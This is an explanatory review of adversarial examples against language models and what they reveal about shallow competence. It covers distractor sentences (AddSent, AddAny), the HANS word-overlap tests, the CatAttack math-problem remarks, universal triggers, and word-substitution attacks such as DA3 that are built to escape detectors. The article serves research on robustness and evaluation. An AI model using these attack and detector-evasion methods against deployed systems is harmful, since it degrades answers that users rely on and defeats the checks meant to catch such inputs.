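# Adversarial examples and uneven performance as evidence of shallow competence in language models

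## Adversarial failures and three ways to read them

An adversarial example is an input that someone has chosen or altered to make a machine-learning model make a mistake, although the right answer stays clear to a person. The idea became familiar through image recognition, where small changes to a picture could lead a program to mislabel it. Researchers now apply it to language models, the programs that write the text in chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. They collect such inputs partly to make the models more reliable and partly as evidence about whether a model that does difficult work well has a general grasp of it or a narrower ability that happens to suit the usual questions.

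Google's Gemini 4 Carbon shows how far apart the two kinds of result can be. It led one widely used ranking of models at its release, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google reveals new Gemini 4 Carbon AI model* (2026). *Hadwiger's Covering Conjecture in Three Dimensions* (Aiger, Har-Peled and Žužić, November 2026) presents a proof that eight smaller copies of any convex solid (one without dents or holes) are enough to cover it. The conjecture dates from 1957, and the best earlier result for convex solids in general needed fourteen copies. An experimental harness (software that runs a model and organises its work) found the proof using Gemini 4 Carbon with little human steering, and the proof-checking program Lean 4 accepted a formal version.

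*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), published two days earlier, gave results on 544 elementary prompts. In one, the model sees a picture of coffee mugs and must count those in front that have no steam. In another, it must name the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign. The prompts come in families of four close variants, and a model passes a family only if it answers every variant correctly on all four attempts. Gemini 4 Carbon passed 80.5 per cent of the families, according to *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions* (Faisal, 2026).

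The two results measure different things. One correct proof counts as a success however many attempts fail, whereas one wrong answer in sixteen fails a family. Kelly and colleagues also kept a seed prompt only if at least one of five models had erred on it, so the exam gives no estimate of how often models fail in ordinary use. The human raters made errors too, averaging 90.8 per cent on a single attempt, against 96 to 98 per cent for the five best models. The pattern of model errors is still odd, because few people who had seen the proof would expect trouble with the mugs.

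Linguists and psychologists have long separated competence, what a system is able to do, from performance, what it does on a given occasion under given limits. Millière and Rathkopf (2024) give two examples in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*: a student who cheats performs well without the competence, while a competent student who panics performs badly. They object that researchers apply the distinction to language models almost only to discount successes. According to the textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), passing or failing one test does not establish whether a system has a capacity.

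### Training a language model

A language model takes in text and assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or a piece of one). Developers train it on an enormous collection of human writing. A training program has the model predict each next token, compares the prediction with the actual token, and slightly adjusts the model's internal numbers to make that token more probable. Developers don't program in the rules of arithmetic or grammar. Training strengthens whatever improves the predictions, whether that is a general method, a memorised passage or a rough rule of thumb.

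The model produced by this stage continues text but does not reliably answer questions. Developers therefore train it further on instructions paired with good responses, and often on people's ratings of its responses. This second stage seems to change how the model uses its abilities more than the abilities themselves, at least in language tasks. *Large Language Models as Neurolinguistic Subjects* (2024) compared models before and after instruction training and found that prompted answers improved while a measure taken inside the network barely changed. Song, Han and Goodman (2026), in *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures*, cite evidence that training on ratings can amplify the raters' biases.

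Many developers then add reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The model attempts problems whose answers a program can check, such as a sum with a known result or code with a set of tests, and training makes the successful attempts more probable. Developers usually combine this with worked examples to train a reasoning model, which writes out its working at length before it answers. A model performs a fixed amount of computation for each token, and theoretical results that Millière and Rathkopf cite show that many step-by-step problems require more computation than one pass allows. Each token of working becomes input for the next pass, so longer working lets the model do more computation.

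### Average error and worst-case error

Suppose that questions *x* with right answers *y* come from some source *P*, the same source that supplied the training examples, and write *f(x)* for the model's answer. Ordinary error is the chance of a wrong answer on a fresh question from that source:

$$E_{\text{ordinary}} = \Pr_{(x,y)\sim P}\,[\,f(x)\neq y\,]$$

A distribution shift is a difference between the inputs a model trained on and those on which someone tests it. Li, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey on Out-of-Distribution Evaluation of Neural NLP Models*, treat the main case as a change in the mix of inputs. Error under shift is the same quantity for a test source *Q* with a different mix:

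$$E_{\text{shift}} = \Pr_{(x,y)\sim Q}\,[\,f(x)\neq y\,], \qquad Q(x)\neq P(x)$$

For worst-case error, let *S(x)* be the set of rewrites of a question that keep its meaning and its right answer, the original wording included. The model now fails a question if any one of the rewrites defeats it:

$$E_{\text{worst}} = \Pr_{(x,y)\sim P}\,[\,f(x')\neq y \text{ for some } x'\in S(x)\,]$$

Average error and worst-case error can differ widely. For example, a test might have 100 questions, each worded in 20 ways that mean the same thing. Suppose a model answers every version of 60 questions correctly and fails exactly one version of each of the other 40. It makes 40 errors on 2,000 prompts, so its average error is 2 per cent. Its worst-case error is 40 per cent, because 40 of the 100 questions have a wording that it gets wrong.

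If all of those 40 failures occur in one style of wording, such as placing the question before the facts, a test in that style alone gives an error rate of 40 per cent and the pattern is easy to find. If they are spread evenly, two to a style, every style has an error rate of 2 per cent and the failures can be found only by searching through the wordings. Random errors can also make the worst-case error rate much higher than the average. A model that fails at random on 2 per cent of prompts would fail at least one of 20 wordings on about 33 per cent of questions (1 − 0.98²⁰). A high worst-case rate is therefore weak evidence of a systematic fault until someone has compared it with the rate that random errors would produce.

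A model's error rate on ordinary test data can make it look more competent than it is. One cause is a shortcut, a rule that gives right answers on the training data for reasons unrelated to the task and fails on data where those reasons no longer hold. Li and colleagues report that in one collection of newspaper articles, 88.6 per cent of the reference summaries drew on the first half of the article. A program that favoured the opening would score well on that collection but badly on documents whose main point comes at the end.

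Data contamination, where the training data includes test questions or near copies of them, has a similar effect. Kelly and colleagues wrote new prompts to avoid it, and according to Faisal they keep 432 of the 544 private. When a model scores lower on a fresh version of an old test, part of the drop may be because contamination had inflated the original score.

### Four kinds of test

The word "adversarial" covers tests that support quite different conclusions. An optimised input is found by a program that searches for a failure, using either the model's internal numbers or only its answers. The input may be a string of nonsense. Finding one shows that a failing input exists, which is relevant to worst-case error but gives little evidence of how often a user would encounter one.

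In a hand-made perturbation, a person edits an existing question without changing its answer, for instance by misspelling a word or adding an irrelevant remark. The editor is usually testing for a particular shortcut that the model might use, so a lower score suggests a cause, but only if the edited question is as clear as the original. Testers can check this by giving the edited version to people.

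A rare version of a known task changes the right answer, so it measures a model's error under shift, not whether the model treats equivalent wordings alike. *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds* (2026) placed models in imaginary worlds with altered physical laws, including one where force equals mass times velocity instead of mass times acceleration. Across 45 numerical predictions in that world, the models never got the direction of a change wrong, but their calculations broke down when they had to apply a law in a new domain.

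Some failures occur without any alteration to the input. *An Exam for Active Observers* (2026) set 85 visual questions across 17 tasks, such as counting tangled loops. GPT-5.5 solved 10.6 per cent and Claude Fable 5 solved 3.5 per cent, while three human participants averaged 96.1 per cent. This is a plain weak spot because ordinary error is already high, and the models have no good score on a standard version that the failure could undermine. Song and colleagues similarly distinguish poor performance from performance that looks adequate but is unstable under small variations.

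### The three readings

On the missing-competence reading, a failure shows that the model never had a general grasp of the task, and that its successes came from memorised cases or shortcuts. Millière and Rathkopf give the example of a giant lookup table of sums, which is right about every sum it contains and useless for any other. Li and colleagues open their survey with an inference of this type: language models had passed standard tests, but failed on altered or unfamiliar text, and so lacked human-level understanding of language. Song and colleagues trace some failures to next-token training, which on the accounts they review favours the completion of familiar patterns over deliberate reasoning. (Whether even a fully general procedure would amount to understanding is a separate, philosophical dispute.)

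Under the distribution-shift reading, the model learned the task over a limited range, and the test falls outside that range. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* describes a result that can be read this way. Guanghan Ning gave Claude Opus 5 a private set of puzzle games with hidden rules. On a puzzle that used common mechanics, the model stated the rules before its first move. When a game combined rules in a less familiar way, it scored below the older Opus 4.8. Ning thinks the pattern fits training on games of that genre, though his test cannot identify what data Anthropic used. Outsiders can seldom inspect a leading model's training data, so they have to guess where its familiar range ends.

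On the performance-limit reading the model has the ability, and something kept it from being used. Millière and Rathkopf separate three such obstacles:

- The test may demand an unrelated skill. A model asked which of "Every child has studied" and "Every child have studied" is the better sentence may choose badly, and still assign the correct sentence the higher probability when a researcher measures the two directly.
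- The model may have too little computation, like a student who fails a problem in the head and solves it at once on paper.
- One process in the network may interfere with another. In small networks that researchers trained on clock arithmetic (where 9 + 5 = 2), a general method had already formed while memorised answers still spoiled the results on new sums.

This reading can be used to excuse any failure, so it is justified only when someone identifies the limit, removes it, and finds that the model then answers correctly.

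Four kinds of evidence help to separate the readings. One is the minimal pair, two prompts that differ in one fact that reverses the right answer. For example, the answer to "The library closes at six and it is now five; can I still return a book at the desk?" changes from yes to no if "five" is replaced with "seven".

| Evidence | Missing competence predicts | Distribution shift predicts | Performance limit predicts |
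|---|---|---|---|
| More training data | Examples of the failed variant repair that variant, and the next variant fails again | Examples from the missing range repair the whole range | Practice with the format or the misleading cue is enough; lessons in the task add little |
| More working time | Little gain, since a longer working applies the same wrong rule | A gain only where the working turns the unfamiliar case into familiar steps | A large gain if computation was short; little if the obstacle lies in the input format |
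| A minimal pair | The same answer to both prompts, because the cue behind the answer has not changed | Both right in familiar settings, errors in unfamiliar ones | Errors under the limit, both right without it |
| Inside the network | Memorised cases or a surface rule, and no use of the deciding fact | A sound procedure that familiar inputs set off and unfamiliar ones do not | The right fact or procedure, with something blocking its effect on the answer |

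None of these tests is conclusive alone. If a model improves after extra training on a variant it failed, the improvement fits two readings equally well until someone tests the model on another variant that the training left out. Giving a model more time to work is easier, and it does raise reasoning models' scores on difficult mathematics, but the gain may come from more computation or from reaching the answer indirectly through familiar steps.

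A fact can leave a trace inside a network without influencing the answer, so finding the trace doesn't show that the model uses the fact. *Competence-Based Analysis of Language Models* (2023) therefore counts a model as competent only if the properties that matter to the task, and no others, drive its behaviour. To show this, a researcher has to change the trace and see whether the answer changes. *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models* (2023) proposes a simpler proxy, which treats the probabilities a model assigns to whole sentences as its competence and its prompted answers as its performance. Researchers can use this proxy only on models whose probabilities they can read.

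Different readings may well fit the same model on different tasks. Its training covered some subjects densely and others hardly at all, and answers are far easier to check automatically in mathematics and code than elsewhere. A shortage of computation affects long problems but not short ones. Kelly and colleagues found that extra reasoning helped much less on visual prompts than on text and symbols, so a lack of working time explains the visual errors poorly even where it explains others well. A model can also have several procedures for a single task. Millière and Rathkopf point to small trained networks that held both a general method and a cruder one, with both contributing to the answer. If large models are similar, a wrong answer may come from the crude method even though the network also contains the general one.

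## Added sentences and word overlap in early language-understanding models

In the late 2010s, researchers usually tested language understanding by collecting thousands of questions for a single task, training a model on most of them and measuring its error on the rest. From 2018 they often started with a model already trained on general text, such as Google's BERT, and fine-tuned it, meaning they trained it further on the task. Training and test questions came from the same source, so a shortcut that worked on one set usually worked on the other. Several teams therefore wrote new questions on which a particular shortcut would give the wrong answer.

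### Distracting sentences in reading comprehension

The Stanford Question Answering Dataset (SQuAD) has 107,785 questions about paragraphs from Wikipedia, and the answer to each is a phrase in its paragraph. Systems receive an F1 score, which measures how far the words of their answer overlap with those of the right one. By 2017 the best system scored 84.7 out of 100, and people scored 91.2. Jia and Liang (2017), in *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems*, tested such systems by adding a sentence to the end of each paragraph that resembled the question without answering it. Their procedure, AddSent, builds the sentence in four steps:

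1. A program changes names, numbers and adjectives in the question. "What ABC division handles domestic television distribution?" becomes a question about NBC and foreign distribution.
2. It picks a fake answer of the same grammatical type as the right one, in this case "Central Park".
3. About 50 hand-written rules turn the altered question and the fake answer into a statement: "The NBC division of Central Park handles foreign television distribution."
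4. Paid workers correct the grammar and discard any sentence that contradicts the right answer.

AddSent then tries each surviving sentence on the model, up to five per question, and keeps the one that produces the worst answer.

According to one paragraph, John Elway won Super Bowl XXXIII at age 38. When asked which quarterback was 38 in that game, a leading system correctly answered Elway. Jia and Liang then added the sentence "Quarterback Jeff Dean had jersey number 37 in Champ Bowl XXXIV" to the paragraph, and the system's answer changed to Jeff Dean.

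Across sixteen published systems, the average score fell from 75.4 to 36.4. Part of that drop comes from choosing the worst of several attempts, which also exposes random errors. Human readers' scores fell from 92.6 to 79.5 under the same procedure. When Jia and Liang added one approved sentence at random, people scored 89.2 and the sixteen systems averaged about 47, so most of the systems' drop remained. In a closer study of four systems, 96.6 per cent of the new errors were phrases from the added sentence, compared with 27.3 per cent of people's new errors. The systems seem to have looked for passages that shared words with the question, and had trouble telling them from passages that answered it.

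A stronger variant, AddAny, drops the requirement of grammar. A program searches for ten words, drawn from common English and from the question itself, that push the model's score down. The average for four systems fell to 6.7. The word strings were gibberish, and most of them worked much less well on systems other than the one that the program had searched against. (Researchers later developed automated searches of this kind much further.)

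Jia and Liang also retrained one system with distracting sentences in its training data, and its score under AddSent rose from 34.8 to 70.4. When they moved the added sentence to the start of the paragraph and used different fake answers, the score fell to 39.2. The system had probably learned to ignore the last sentence and the original fake answers.

### Word overlap between two sentences

In natural language inference, a model decides whether one sentence implies another. The usual training set was MNLI, with 392,702 sentence pairs. McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, suspected that models trained on it relied on shared words. They counted 2,158 training pairs that fitted the rule "a sentence implies any other sentence made from its words" and only 261 that contradicted it, so a model that followed the rule would seldom be penalized for it in training.

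Their test set, HANS, has 30,000 pairs built from templates. It targets three versions of the rule, each narrower than the one before it in the table. The rule gives the right answer for half of the pairs and the wrong answer for the rest.

| Rule | Pair on which it misleads | BERT where the rule is right | BERT where it misleads | Three other models where it misleads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap: a sentence implies anything made from its words | "The doctor was paid by the actor" / "The doctor paid the actor" | 95% | 16% | 1–2% |
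| Subsequence: it implies any unbroken run of its words | "The doctor near the actor danced" / "The actor danced" | 99% | 4% | 2–6% |
| Constituent: it implies any complete clause or phrase within it | "If the artist slept, the actor ran" / "The artist slept" | 98% | 16% | 1–11% |

BERT scored 84 per cent on ordinary MNLI questions. Guessing would have scored 50 per cent on the misleading pairs, so the models' near-zero scores indicate that they consistently applied a wrong rule. Online workers found HANS harder than MNLI and averaged 76 per cent, but they did about equally well on both halves of HANS (75 and 77 per cent). Linguists averaged 97 per cent.

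BERT failed on every pair in which the subject and object change places, such as "The senators mentioned the artist" and "The artist mentioned the senators". Yet earlier work had found that the same BERT model was good at matching verbs to their subjects. McCoy and colleagues infer that it had the relevant information, but that the training signal from MNLI was too weak for it to learn to use that information for inference.

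They checked this by adding 30,000 HANS-like pairs to the training data. BERT then scored 100 per cent on all six parts of HANS. To see whether it had only memorised the templates, they repeated the training with some templates left out, and the results were mixed. BERT did well on withheld sentences that opened with words like "probably" and "certainly", but it failed completely on passives. When the training data included only passive pairs in which the first sentence did not support the second, BERT also rejected every valid passive inference, although it had accepted them all before the extra training. On a separate set of comparisons between animals and people, accuracy on misleading pairs rose from 28 to 73 per cent for short sentences but only from 26 to 33 per cent for long ones.

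BERT's weakness is still easy to reproduce. In *UNMASK* (2026), BERT with ordinary fine-tuning scored 84.6 per cent on MNLI but 9.5 per cent on the misleading lexical-overlap pairs. A method that looks for shortcuts in the data and trains against them raised the score on those pairs to 54.3 per cent, though results varied widely between runs.

### Cue words in arguments

Shared words were one of several cues that models relied on. In the Argument Reasoning Comprehension Task, a model reads a claim and a reason, then chooses which of two further statements makes the reason support the claim. In one example, the claim is that Google is not a harmful monopoly, and the reason is that people can choose not to use it. The right statement is that other search engines do not redirect to Google, and the wrong one is that they all do. In *Probing Neural Network Comprehension of Natural Language Arguments*,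 Niven and Kao (2019) found that BERT's best run scored 77 per cent, three points below the average for untrained people. This surprised them because the task seems to need knowledge of the world that nobody had given the model.

They measured how useful single words were as cues. Let *c* be the share of questions in which a word occurs in only one of the two statements, and *p* the share of those in which that statement is right. A program that picks the statement with the word, and guesses when the word does not help, has an accuracy of

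$$A = c\,p + \frac{1-c}{2}$$

The strongest single cue, "not", has a *c* of 0.64 and a *p* of 0.61 over the whole dataset, so *A* is about 57 per cent. In the test portion, *A* is only about 52 per cent, so "not" alone explains little of BERT's score. But when Niven and Kao removed the claim and the reason, leaving only the two statements, BERT's best run still reached 71 per cent. BERT had no argument to reason about in that test, so it must have combined many weak cues.

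A model that can succeed from cues alone might still use the argument when given one. To test this, Niven and Kao added a copy of each question with the claim reversed, for instance to "Google is a harmful monopoly", which also reversed the right choice. Each question and its copy formed a minimal pair, and every cue in the statements pointed to the right and the wrong choice equally often. BERT's best run fell to 53 per cent and its average to 50. Niven and Kao concluded that BERT had learned nothing about argument comprehension. That is convincing for the model they tested, but its 1,210 training questions may have been too few to teach it anything better than cues.

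### Inoculation by fine-tuning

A low score on an altered test can come from a gap in the training data or from something the model cannot learn. Liu, Schwartz and Smith (2019), in *Inoculation by Fine-Tuning*, propose a way to tell these two causes apart. They take a model that does well on the original test and badly on the altered one, train it a little more on a small number of altered examples, and measure both scores again.

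If the model now does well on both tests, the original data probably lacked variety and the model could have learned the cases all along. If neither score moves, Liu and colleagues take the result as evidence of a weakness in that type of model. Sometimes the original score falls, which suggests that the two tests conflict, perhaps because one of them contains cues of its own. They tried two models on each of six tests:

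| Test | Change to the input | Gap after extra training | Original score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word overlap | "and true is true" at the end of the second sentence | Almost closed | Held |
| Negation | "and false is not true" at the end of the second sentence | Almost closed | Held |
| Spelling errors | Misspelled words | Little change | Held |
| Length mismatch | "and true is true" five times after the first sentence | Little change | Held |
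| Numerical reasoning | New sentence pairs about quantities | Closed | Fell |
| Adversarial SQuAD | A distracting sentence after the paragraph | About 60 per cent closed | Fell |

On the word-overlap and negation tests, one model needed only 100 examples to close more than 90 per cent of the gap. The result on the numerical test looked too good, because a model is unlikely to learn algebra from 50 or 100 sentence pairs. Liu and colleagues found that three simple rules about the phrases "more than" and "less than" gave the right answer on 82 per cent of that test, so the model had replaced its old shortcut with a new one.

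The same could be true of the tests that seem to show a gap in the data. A model can recover on the word-overlap test just by learning to ignore "and true is true", much as Jia and Liang's retrained system ignored the last sentence. Inoculation is therefore better evidence that a failure is easy to remove than of what the model has learned. McCoy and colleagues' withheld templates are a stricter check. The evidence for a weakness in the model is also modest on length mismatch, where one of the two models initially lost only 2.5 points.

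### Larger models in 2023

Gupta, Rajendhran and colleagues (2023), in *Whispers of Doubt Amidst Echoes of Triumph in NLP Robustness*, asked whether bigger models had made these tests obsolete. They fine-tuned 19 models, the largest about 200 times the size of the smallest, on data used in recent research papers. For each altered test, they reported the best score among models that had reached at least 85 per cent on the unaltered version, so a typical model scored lower than the reported figures.

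Some tests were no longer difficult for models. Models passed the tests that involved judging whether a review is positive or negative, and the best score on the lexical-overlap part of HANS was 98.9 per cent. Models still did poorly on the subsequence and constituent parts, where the best scores were 70.3 and 71.2 per cent. On SQuAD with one random distracting sentence added, the best score was 85.0, far above the scores of the 2017 systems but 8.8 points below the same model's ordinary result. Human scores had fallen by 3.4 points. On the third round of ANLI, a collection of inference questions that people wrote specifically to make models fail, the best score was only 49.6 per cent.

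Training data again mattered as well as size. An 11-billion-parameter model trained on WANLI, a more carefully built collection, scored lower on its ordinary test (78.3 per cent), but its accuracy did not collapse on any part of HANS.

Gupta and colleagues were also sceptical of programs that attack a model by swapping words or letters until its answer changes. A swap can change the meaning of the sentence, and then the new answer may be right, but researchers had counted every changed answer as a success. Using GPT-4 to judge the results, Gupta's team estimated that three of five attack programs had changed which answer was right in about 40 per cent of cases, and a fourth in more. GPT-4's error rate was 10 to 20 per cent, so these figures are rough.

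Their revised success rate also leaves out attacks that a separate detector catches. On that measure, one program's success rate against a version of GPT-2 fell from 94.9 to 6 per cent, though they had trained the detector on that program's output. Detection matters for security but not for judging competence, because the model behind the detector still gave the wrong answer. The changed meanings are the more serious problem for anyone who treats such attacks as evidence of shallow understanding. Jia and Liang's added sentences have this problem much less often. In a manual check of 100 failures, they found only one where the added sentence could pass for an answer.

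### Chat models and later systems

Chat models answer these questions without fine-tuning on MNLI, so they have had less chance to learn its particular shortcuts. Yuan, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Do LLMs Overcome Shortcut Learning?*, tested several of them on the HANS pairs. GPT-4 scored 85.6 per cent on ordinary MNLI questions, almost the same as BERT in 2019. On misleading pairs it scored 100 per cent for lexical overlap, 73.5 for subsequence and 80.0 for constituent, where BERT had scored 16, 4 and 16. The two models were evidently solving the standard test in different ways. But Google's Gemini-Pro scored below 50 per cent on the subsequence and constituent pairs, and the 13-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 2 scored 6.0 and 0.8.

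Not having the chance to reason step by step explains only some of GPT-4's errors. When Yuan and colleagues told it to reason this way, its constituent score rose to 94.0 per cent but its subsequence score fell to 61.3. Cue words still seemed to affect it. Adding phrases such as "and green is not red" to the end of the second sentence cut its MNLI score to 54.3 per cent. Adding phrases like "red is red" to the first sentence cut it to 67.4, so the oddness of the added text probably accounts for part of the larger drop.

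Distracting text also remained a problem in 2024. In *Seemingly Plausible Distractors in Multi-Hop Reasoning* (2024), adding four plausible fake paragraphs lowered GPT-4's F1 score from 91.1 to 77.0 on questions that require several facts. Madaan, Esiobu and colleagues (2024) found in *Lost in Inference* that even the largest Llama 3.1 model scored below 70 per cent on ANLI. When they read 40 of its errors on MNLI, however, the right answer was open to some dispute in every case.

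All of these models now have stronger successors. *JustLogic* (2025) offers a related measurement for a recent one on a different test of deduction, where a word-overlap rule also gives many right answers. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 88.8 per cent overall and 83.2 per cent on the questions that the rule gets wrong. The older GPT-4o scored 65.6 and 55.1 per cent on the same two measures.

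## Phrases found by automated search that make models err

Niven and Kao altered their questions by hand because they suspected a particular shortcut. A search program can find weaknesses that nobody suspected. It adds text to an input and measures how the model responds. It then changes the text, keeping changes that make errors more likely, and repeats this until the model fails or the search reaches a set limit. Jia and Liang's AddAny was an early search of this kind. Access to the model's internal numbers speeds up the search, because the program can calculate which changes look promising.

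Some searches look for a single phrase that causes errors on many inputs. *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP* (2019) describes one that used 2,000 SQuAD questions and a deliberately simple reading model. The resulting phrases made that model give an answer chosen in advance on nearly half of the "who", "when" and "where" questions. They also worked to some degree on more advanced models with different designs, which suggests that the fault is not peculiar to one network.

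### CatAttack

Rajeev, Ramamurthy and colleagues (2025), in *Cats Confuse Reasoning LLM*, looked for phrases that would mislead reasoning models on math problems. Searching against DeepSeek R1 was slow and expensive, so they ran their search, CatAttack, against DeepSeek V3, a weaker model of the same lineage. They then tried the successful results on R1.

V3 answered 1,618 of 2,000 problems correctly. CatAttack found altered versions of 574 of these that V3 got wrong, and R1 got 114 of the 574 wrong. Rajeev and colleagues read these 114 and found that only 60 per cent kept their original meaning. R1's answer was actually wrong in about 80 per cent of those, which leaves roughly 55 confirmed failures.

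From these they took three remarks that could follow any problem: a reminder to save at least 20 per cent of one's earnings, the fact that cats sleep for most of their lives, and the question "Could the answer possibly be around 175?" They added each remark to 225 problems and ran every version six times. They also tested a smaller Qwen model trained on R1's outputs.

| Added remark | R1's errors, relative to the unaltered problems | Smaller model's errors, relative to the unaltered problems |
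|---|---|---|
| Saving 20 per cent | 1.7 times | 1.94 times |
| Cats | 1.0 times | 1.24 times |
| "Around 175" | 2.0 times | 1.24 times |
| Any of the three | 3.0 times | 2.83 times |

According to the abstract, the cat sentence more than doubles the chance of a wrong answer. But in these results, the sentence made no difference to R1 and little difference to the smaller model.

The best-known figure is the tripling of R1's error rate, from 1.5 to 4.5 per cent, but chance could account for much of the increase. The higher figure includes every problem on which any of the three remarks led to an error, and Rajeev and colleagues seem to compare it with the error rate for a single attempt. At 1.5 per cent each, three independent attempts at the *unaltered* problem would include an error about 4.4 per cent of the time (1 − 0.985³). The same calculation for the smaller model gives 8.2 per cent,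 and its reported rate was 8.0. The true figures for chance would be somewhat lower, because errors tend to recur on the same hard problems.

The results for single remarks are a fairer comparison, and two of the three remarks raised R1's error rate. But an error rate of 1.5 per cent on 225 problems means only three or four wrong answers per run, so three or four more would double it.

The published examples suggest how a remark can cause an error. In one, a shop costs $25,000 to open, has monthly expenses of $1,500 and pays back its opening cost in ten months, so its monthly revenue must be $4,000. With the savings reminder added, V3 answered $4,625, the revenue the owner would need if she also saved a fifth of her profit. V3 had apparently treated the reminder as part of the problem, and its arithmetic was correct. In another example, R1 correctly found that the side of a triangle was 61.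 When the hint about 175 was added to the end of the problem, R1 made a mistake, ran into contradictions and settled on 175 because of the hint. This hint is relevant to the problem, and a student who was stuck might well follow it too.

A third example is wrong. The problem asks for Bob's weight, given that Jim and Bob together weigh 200 pounds and that Bob's weight minus three times Jim's is a quarter of Bob's. The paper presents a change in the model's answer from 171.43 to 160 as a success for the "around 175" hint. But Bob weighs 160 pounds, so the model 's answer changed from wrong to correct.

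R1 solved nearly all of the unaltered problems, so its extra errors are unlikely to come from a lack of mathematical competence. They are better explained by a performance limit, with the added remark misleading the model. One could still argue that deciding which statements belong to a problem is part of understanding it.

The remarks also appeared to lengthen the answers. With a remark added, 28 per cent of R1's responses were more than 1.5 times as long as its response to the original problem, and 16.2 per cent were more than twice as long. For OpenAI's o1, the figures were 26.4 and 9.9 per cent. However, a reasoning model's responses to the same problem vary in length from run to run, and these figures were not compared with that normal variation. *Excessive Reasoning Attack on Reasoning LLMs* (2025), an independent study, found that CatAttack did not reliably produce longer reasoning.

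Rajeev's team later tested more models, including V3, Qwen 3 and Phi-4. The trade site SafetyNews reports that the odds of a wrong answer rose by up to 700 per cent, depending on the model. A model that seldom erred before could still make few errors after such an increase.

### Why such inputs exist

Most of the theory comes from image recognition. In 2014 Ian Goodfellow and colleagues proposed that networks are vulnerable because they behave too much like weighted sums. Suppose a program scores a picture by multiplying each of its *n* pixel values by a weight *w* and adding up the results. An attacker changes every pixel by a tiny amount *ε*, upwards where the weight is positive and downwards where it is negative. If *m* is the average size of a weight, the score changes by

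$$\Delta = \varepsilon\sum_{i=1}^{n}|w_i| = \varepsilon\, n\, m$$

A colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values. If *ε* and *m* are both 0.01, the score moves by about 15, although no single value has changed noticeably. Random changes of the same size would mostly cancel out and move the score by only about 0.04. This explains why a model can classify a picture correctly despite random noise but misclassify it after a change found by search. The explanation applies less directly to text, because an attacker can't change a word by a tiny amount.

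High accuracy does not rule out such inputs. Zack M. Davis's LessWrong essay *Ironing Out the Squiggles* (2024) describes an experiment in which Justin Gilmer and colleagues trained a network to tell points on one sphere from points on a slightly larger sphere around it. The network made no errors on 10 million random points, but its boundary between the spheres was in the wrong place in most directions, so it would still misclassify some points that were too rare for random testing to find.

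The essay also describes a different explanation, from Andrew Ilyas and colleagues. A network learns whatever helps it predict the label, which can include faint patterns that people don't notice. One such pattern may really be more common in pictures of bicycles than in pictures of birds. If an attacker adds it to a picture of a bird, the network changes its answer, while a person still sees a bird.

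Their main experiment tests whether these patterns carry real information:

1. Take pictures of birds and alter them slightly, so that an existing network classifies them as bicycles. Do the reverse with pictures of bicycles.
2. Label each altered picture with the network's mistaken answer. To a person, every label is now wrong.
3. Train a new network on these pictures alone.
4. Test the new network on ordinary, unaltered pictures.

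The birds and bicycles are the essay's illustration. The new network did well on the ordinary pictures. It could not have learned what a bicycle looks like to a person, because the pictures labelled "bicycle" showed birds. So the patterns that had fooled the first network must also occur in real pictures of bicycles, reliably enough to identify them.

This complicates the idea that adversarial examples reveal shallow learning. A network that uses such patterns has learned something true about the pictures, not just memorised its training data, and it will do well on new pictures from the same source. Its knowledge is still shallow in another sense, because the patterns have little to do with what makes something a bird and an attacker can change them without changing the bird. The theory also explains why an input that fools one network often fools another, since both can learn the same patterns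 from similar data.

All of this evidence concerns images, but there is a partial parallel in text. *Did the Model Understand the Question?* (2018) measured which words most influenced a model that answered questions about tables, then built phrases with no relevant content from words that had too much influence. Four such phrases reduced accuracy from 33.5 to 3.3 per cent, counting a question as failed if any of them made the model err. Phrases made from words with little influence reduced it only to 27.1 per cent. The model was evidently relying on particular words, but the experiment does not establish that those words were good predictors in ordinary questions, as Ilyas's theory would require.

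If useful but fragile patterns are the cause, training could discourage a network from using them. Aleksander Madry and colleagues did this for handwritten digits by searching for damaging changes throughout training and teaching the network to answer correctly despite them. To fool the resulting network, an attacker had to make changes that also meant something to a person, such as deleting part of the loop of a 9 so that it looked like a 7 or a 4. In a comment on the essay, Wei Dai objects that such training may only make a network rely less on certain features, without repairing the underlying fault. (People are not immune either: pictures altered to fool robust networks also changed the judgements of people who saw them briefly.)

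### Unfamiliar texts and invalid examples

On the distribution-shift reading, searched-for texts should look unlike the training data. Wang, Dong and colleagues (2024), in *DA3*, checked this for attacks that replace words in a sentence until a BERT model changes its answer. They measured the model's confidence, meaning the probability it gave to its chosen answer, and the distance of each text from the training data inside the network:

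$$D(x)=\sqrt{(x-\mu)\,\Sigma^{-1}\,(x-\mu)^{\top}}$$

Here *x* is the list of numbers the network uses to represent the text, *μ* is the average of these lists over the training texts, and *Σ* describes how the lists vary across those texts. A text scores highly if it differs from the average in ways that training texts rarely do.

The altered texts tended to lie further away, and the model was less confident about them. On a test of whether two sentences mean the same, its confidence was above 0.9 for most original texts and below 0.6 for most altered ones. Wang and colleagues then built an attack, DA3, that tries to keep its texts close to the training data and the model's confidence high. They also counted how many successful attacks would escape a detector based on each measure. These are their results for BERT on sentences from film reviews:

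| Attack | Succeeded | Succeeded and escaped the confidence detector | Succeeded and escaped the distance detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-Attack | 58.4% | 33.6% | 55.0% |
| TextFooler | 95.2% | 53.5% | 91.9% |
| A2T | 40.3% | 20.7% | 11.8% |
| DA3 | 77.2% | 54.2% | 75.1% |

The distance detector caught most of A2T's successes but hardly any of the other attacks', partly because Wang and colleagues set it to flag very few ordinary texts. Still, most of these altered texts were not extreme enough to stand out individually, so the average difference only weakly supports the distribution-shift reading. The model's low confidence is also partly a result of the method, because a search that stops as soon as the answer changes will often stop at a text where the model gives two answers nearly equal probability.

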